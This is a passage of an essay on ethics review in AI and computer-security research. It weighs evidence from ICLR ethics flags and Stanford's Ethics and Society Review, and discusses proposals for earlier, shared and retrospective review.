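The 17% figure may understate the effect of flags because of other gaps in the evidence. Nishi and colleagues found no confirmed later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers, and they note that authors may have abandoned some of those projects because of the flag. If even one in ten were abandoned for that reason, that would be 141 projects, nearly twice the 76 that visibly changed. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that weren't rejected or withdrawn. Organisers have most influence over papers they want to accept, because they can make acceptance depend on a specific change.

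A flagged paper may also be fine as it is. Reviewers sometimes misunderstand papers, and if they raised a flag only because the authors forgot to mention their ethics committee's approval, adding a sentence resolves it. In six of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, the authors had already been following the practice. Ideally, someone would first have judged which of the 446 flags were justified. Nishi and colleagues also don't report how often the four coders agreed, and it can be hard to tell a "mainly wording" change from a real one.

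Only three of the 25 invited authors gave interviews, so the study can't show what researchers in general think of ethics review. But its main finding, that flags often lead authors to discuss a concern but much less often to do the work differently, is consistent with the incentives and the other audits.

### When the review comes too late

Authors have usually collected their data and run their experiments by the time a reviewer sees their paper. In the best-known case in computer security, University of Minnesota researchers tested whether they could slip flawed code into Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. They submitted the flawed changes to the project without asking its developers. Peer reviewers advised them to contact their university's ethics board, which ruled that the study did not involve human subjects. IEEE S&P accepted the paper, and the authors withdrew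 it in 2021 after a public outcry. By then, the Linux developers had already spent time on the deceptive changes.

Stanford University moved the review to the start of a project. Its Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, controls access to grants from the university's AI institute. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe it in *ESR*. Applicants write a statement of at least a page. In the first part, they describe the risks to society, to particular groups and to other countries. In the second, they explain what principles researchers in their field should follow and how their own design applies them. Stanford added the second part after early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely.

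The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panellists then read each one, usually one from the applicants' broad field and one with a different perspective. The panellists came from departments such as medicine, history, philosophy and computer science. Panellists may approve a proposal, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The institute makes the final decision but releases no money until the review is complete.

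In the first year, the panel asked all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones (29%) to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported all 41. One large project planned AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel noticed that the tutors might focus on students likely to stay and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The researchers agreed to test the tutors with diverse groups and to consult experts on educational inequality throughout.

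Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. After discussions with the panel, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper about the project. Early review doesn't always change researchers' conduct, and in this case it changed only the wording of their papers. The explanation may influence people who build on the research, but an employer who wants to spy on staff can ignore it.

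### What the Stanford researchers reported

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again. The 58% isn't directly comparable with the 17% in the ICLR study, because the Stanford researchers were judging themselves, while the ICLR figure depends on changes that outsiders could find in a paper. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects whose leaders didn't reply, the Stanford figure would drop to 38%.

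The interviews give a stricter measure. Of 16 researchers, four (25%) could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One team reorganised its whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to influence their work later, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that worried the panel, so even this early review came too late. The 25% figure is much closer to the ICLR result, although the sample is tiny.

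The panel was good at finding risks that applicants had missed or left out, and raised new ones for 26 of the 35 small projects. This supports the view that researchers foresee more when somebody outside the team asks questions. But Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't know what the researchers' attitudes had been beforehand. Some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The panel planned to look at projects again through their annual grant reports, which could show whether teams had kept their promises, but the 2021 paper came too soon to report on that.

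By November 2024 the review had covered over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, with over $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The risks raised most often were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening existing inequalities (60%). Stanford HAI gives no new figure for how many projects changed, so the review's growth shows that it is practical but doesn't show whether it works.

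One case from the Stanford review is nonetheless encouraging. A Stanford team proposed software to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and examples in the application form led the researchers to see, before they started work, that someone could use it to design poisons. Fabio Urbina's team had noticed the same danger only after building its drug-discovery tool. The Stanford researchers promised to monitor how people used the software. When the panel pressed for more, they consulted policymakers and other scientists and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. The Stanford review then developed its own.

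### Should an ethics flag follow a paper?

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should have to confidentially tell the new conference about any earlier ethics flag and explain whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the problem without revealing the earlier review to the other reviewers. This would take little effort and give authors a reason to keep promises they now tend to break.

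Requiring authors to report earlier flags would also prolong the effect of mistaken ones. A single hurried reviewer can raise a flag, and honest authors would then have to defend themselves at every conference they tried, while dishonest authors could avoid this by keeping quiet. It would be fairer to carry over only the flags that an ethics reviewer had upheld. Conferences could also share these flags directly instead of relying on authors to report them. ICML may already pass on the names of people who break its rules, so sharing flags would not be entirely new.

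Consistency is a problem too. One researcher interviewed by Hantke and colleagues had seen one leading security conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Most interviewees liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four conferences but doubted that organisations with separate managements and tight schedules could run it. Some suggested a shared body that would write common principles and leave individual cases to each conference, which seems more realistic.

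Jinnath and Zhao propose automatically preventing contradictory answers, setting a minimum length for explanations, and having reviewers look harder at papers that don't discuss risks. The last proposal is the most promising. A minimum length would mostly produce longer explanations, which a language model can write in seconds.

### How early, and who would do it?

Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to review the ethics of a project before the authors carry it out. This would address the timing problem but take a lot of work. Stanford had about 15 panellists in a year with 41 proposals. At that ratio, reviewing only as many projects as ICLR flagged in 2026 would take about 400 people, and a conference can't know in advance which projects its reviewers will flag. Many papers also change direction several times before submission. A conference could start with projects that involve experimenting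 on people without their consent or releasing a tool that attacks computer systems, because a late objection is least useful in those cases.

Funders are better placed to review early, because they already read proposals and researchers want their money. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme reviewed the ethics of every proposal it was considering for funding, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes. Do and colleagues suggest that funders could require each proposal to include an analysis of unintended consequences. Stanford HAI has similarly advised the US National Science Foundation to ask applicants to describe potential harms as well as benefits, and to recruit extra reviewers to assess them.

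Just asking about risks on a form may achieve very little. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanotechnology researchers had to list the risks of their proposed work, including risks to society. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt unqualified to answer. Those who considered wider risks had brought in specialists from other fields, much as Stanford's panel does for its applicants.

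Voluntary advice has a different weakness, because researchers who don't suspect a problem have no reason to ask for it. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) suggests that conferences recruit experts whom authors can consult. Two senior researchers in the study by Hantke and colleagues said that the security community once had such a service, but that it closed because few people used it.

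Companies now do much of the most powerful AI research, and they don't depend on grants. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require an ethics review before granting some other resource that every team needs, such as permission to hire. Computing time would work even better for AI, since a team that wants to train a large model has to ask for it.

Even an early review of a proposal can't catch everything. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident during another study, and a panel reading their plans would have had no reason to ask about it. Reviewers of finished papers are similarly limited, because they can flag only what they happen to think of. One researcher Hantke and colleagues interviewed suggested that ethics committees also read a random sample of unflagged papers, which would at least catch problems that technical reviewers tend to overlook.

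*Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that approval before a study begins has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that studies also need review afterwards. AI conferences could try this with little effort. Two years after publication, the organisers could pick 50 papers at random, ask the authors and some users what had gone wrong, and compare the answers with the original checklists and flags. They would then know, for the first time, how often their reviewers' concerns had matched the actual problems.
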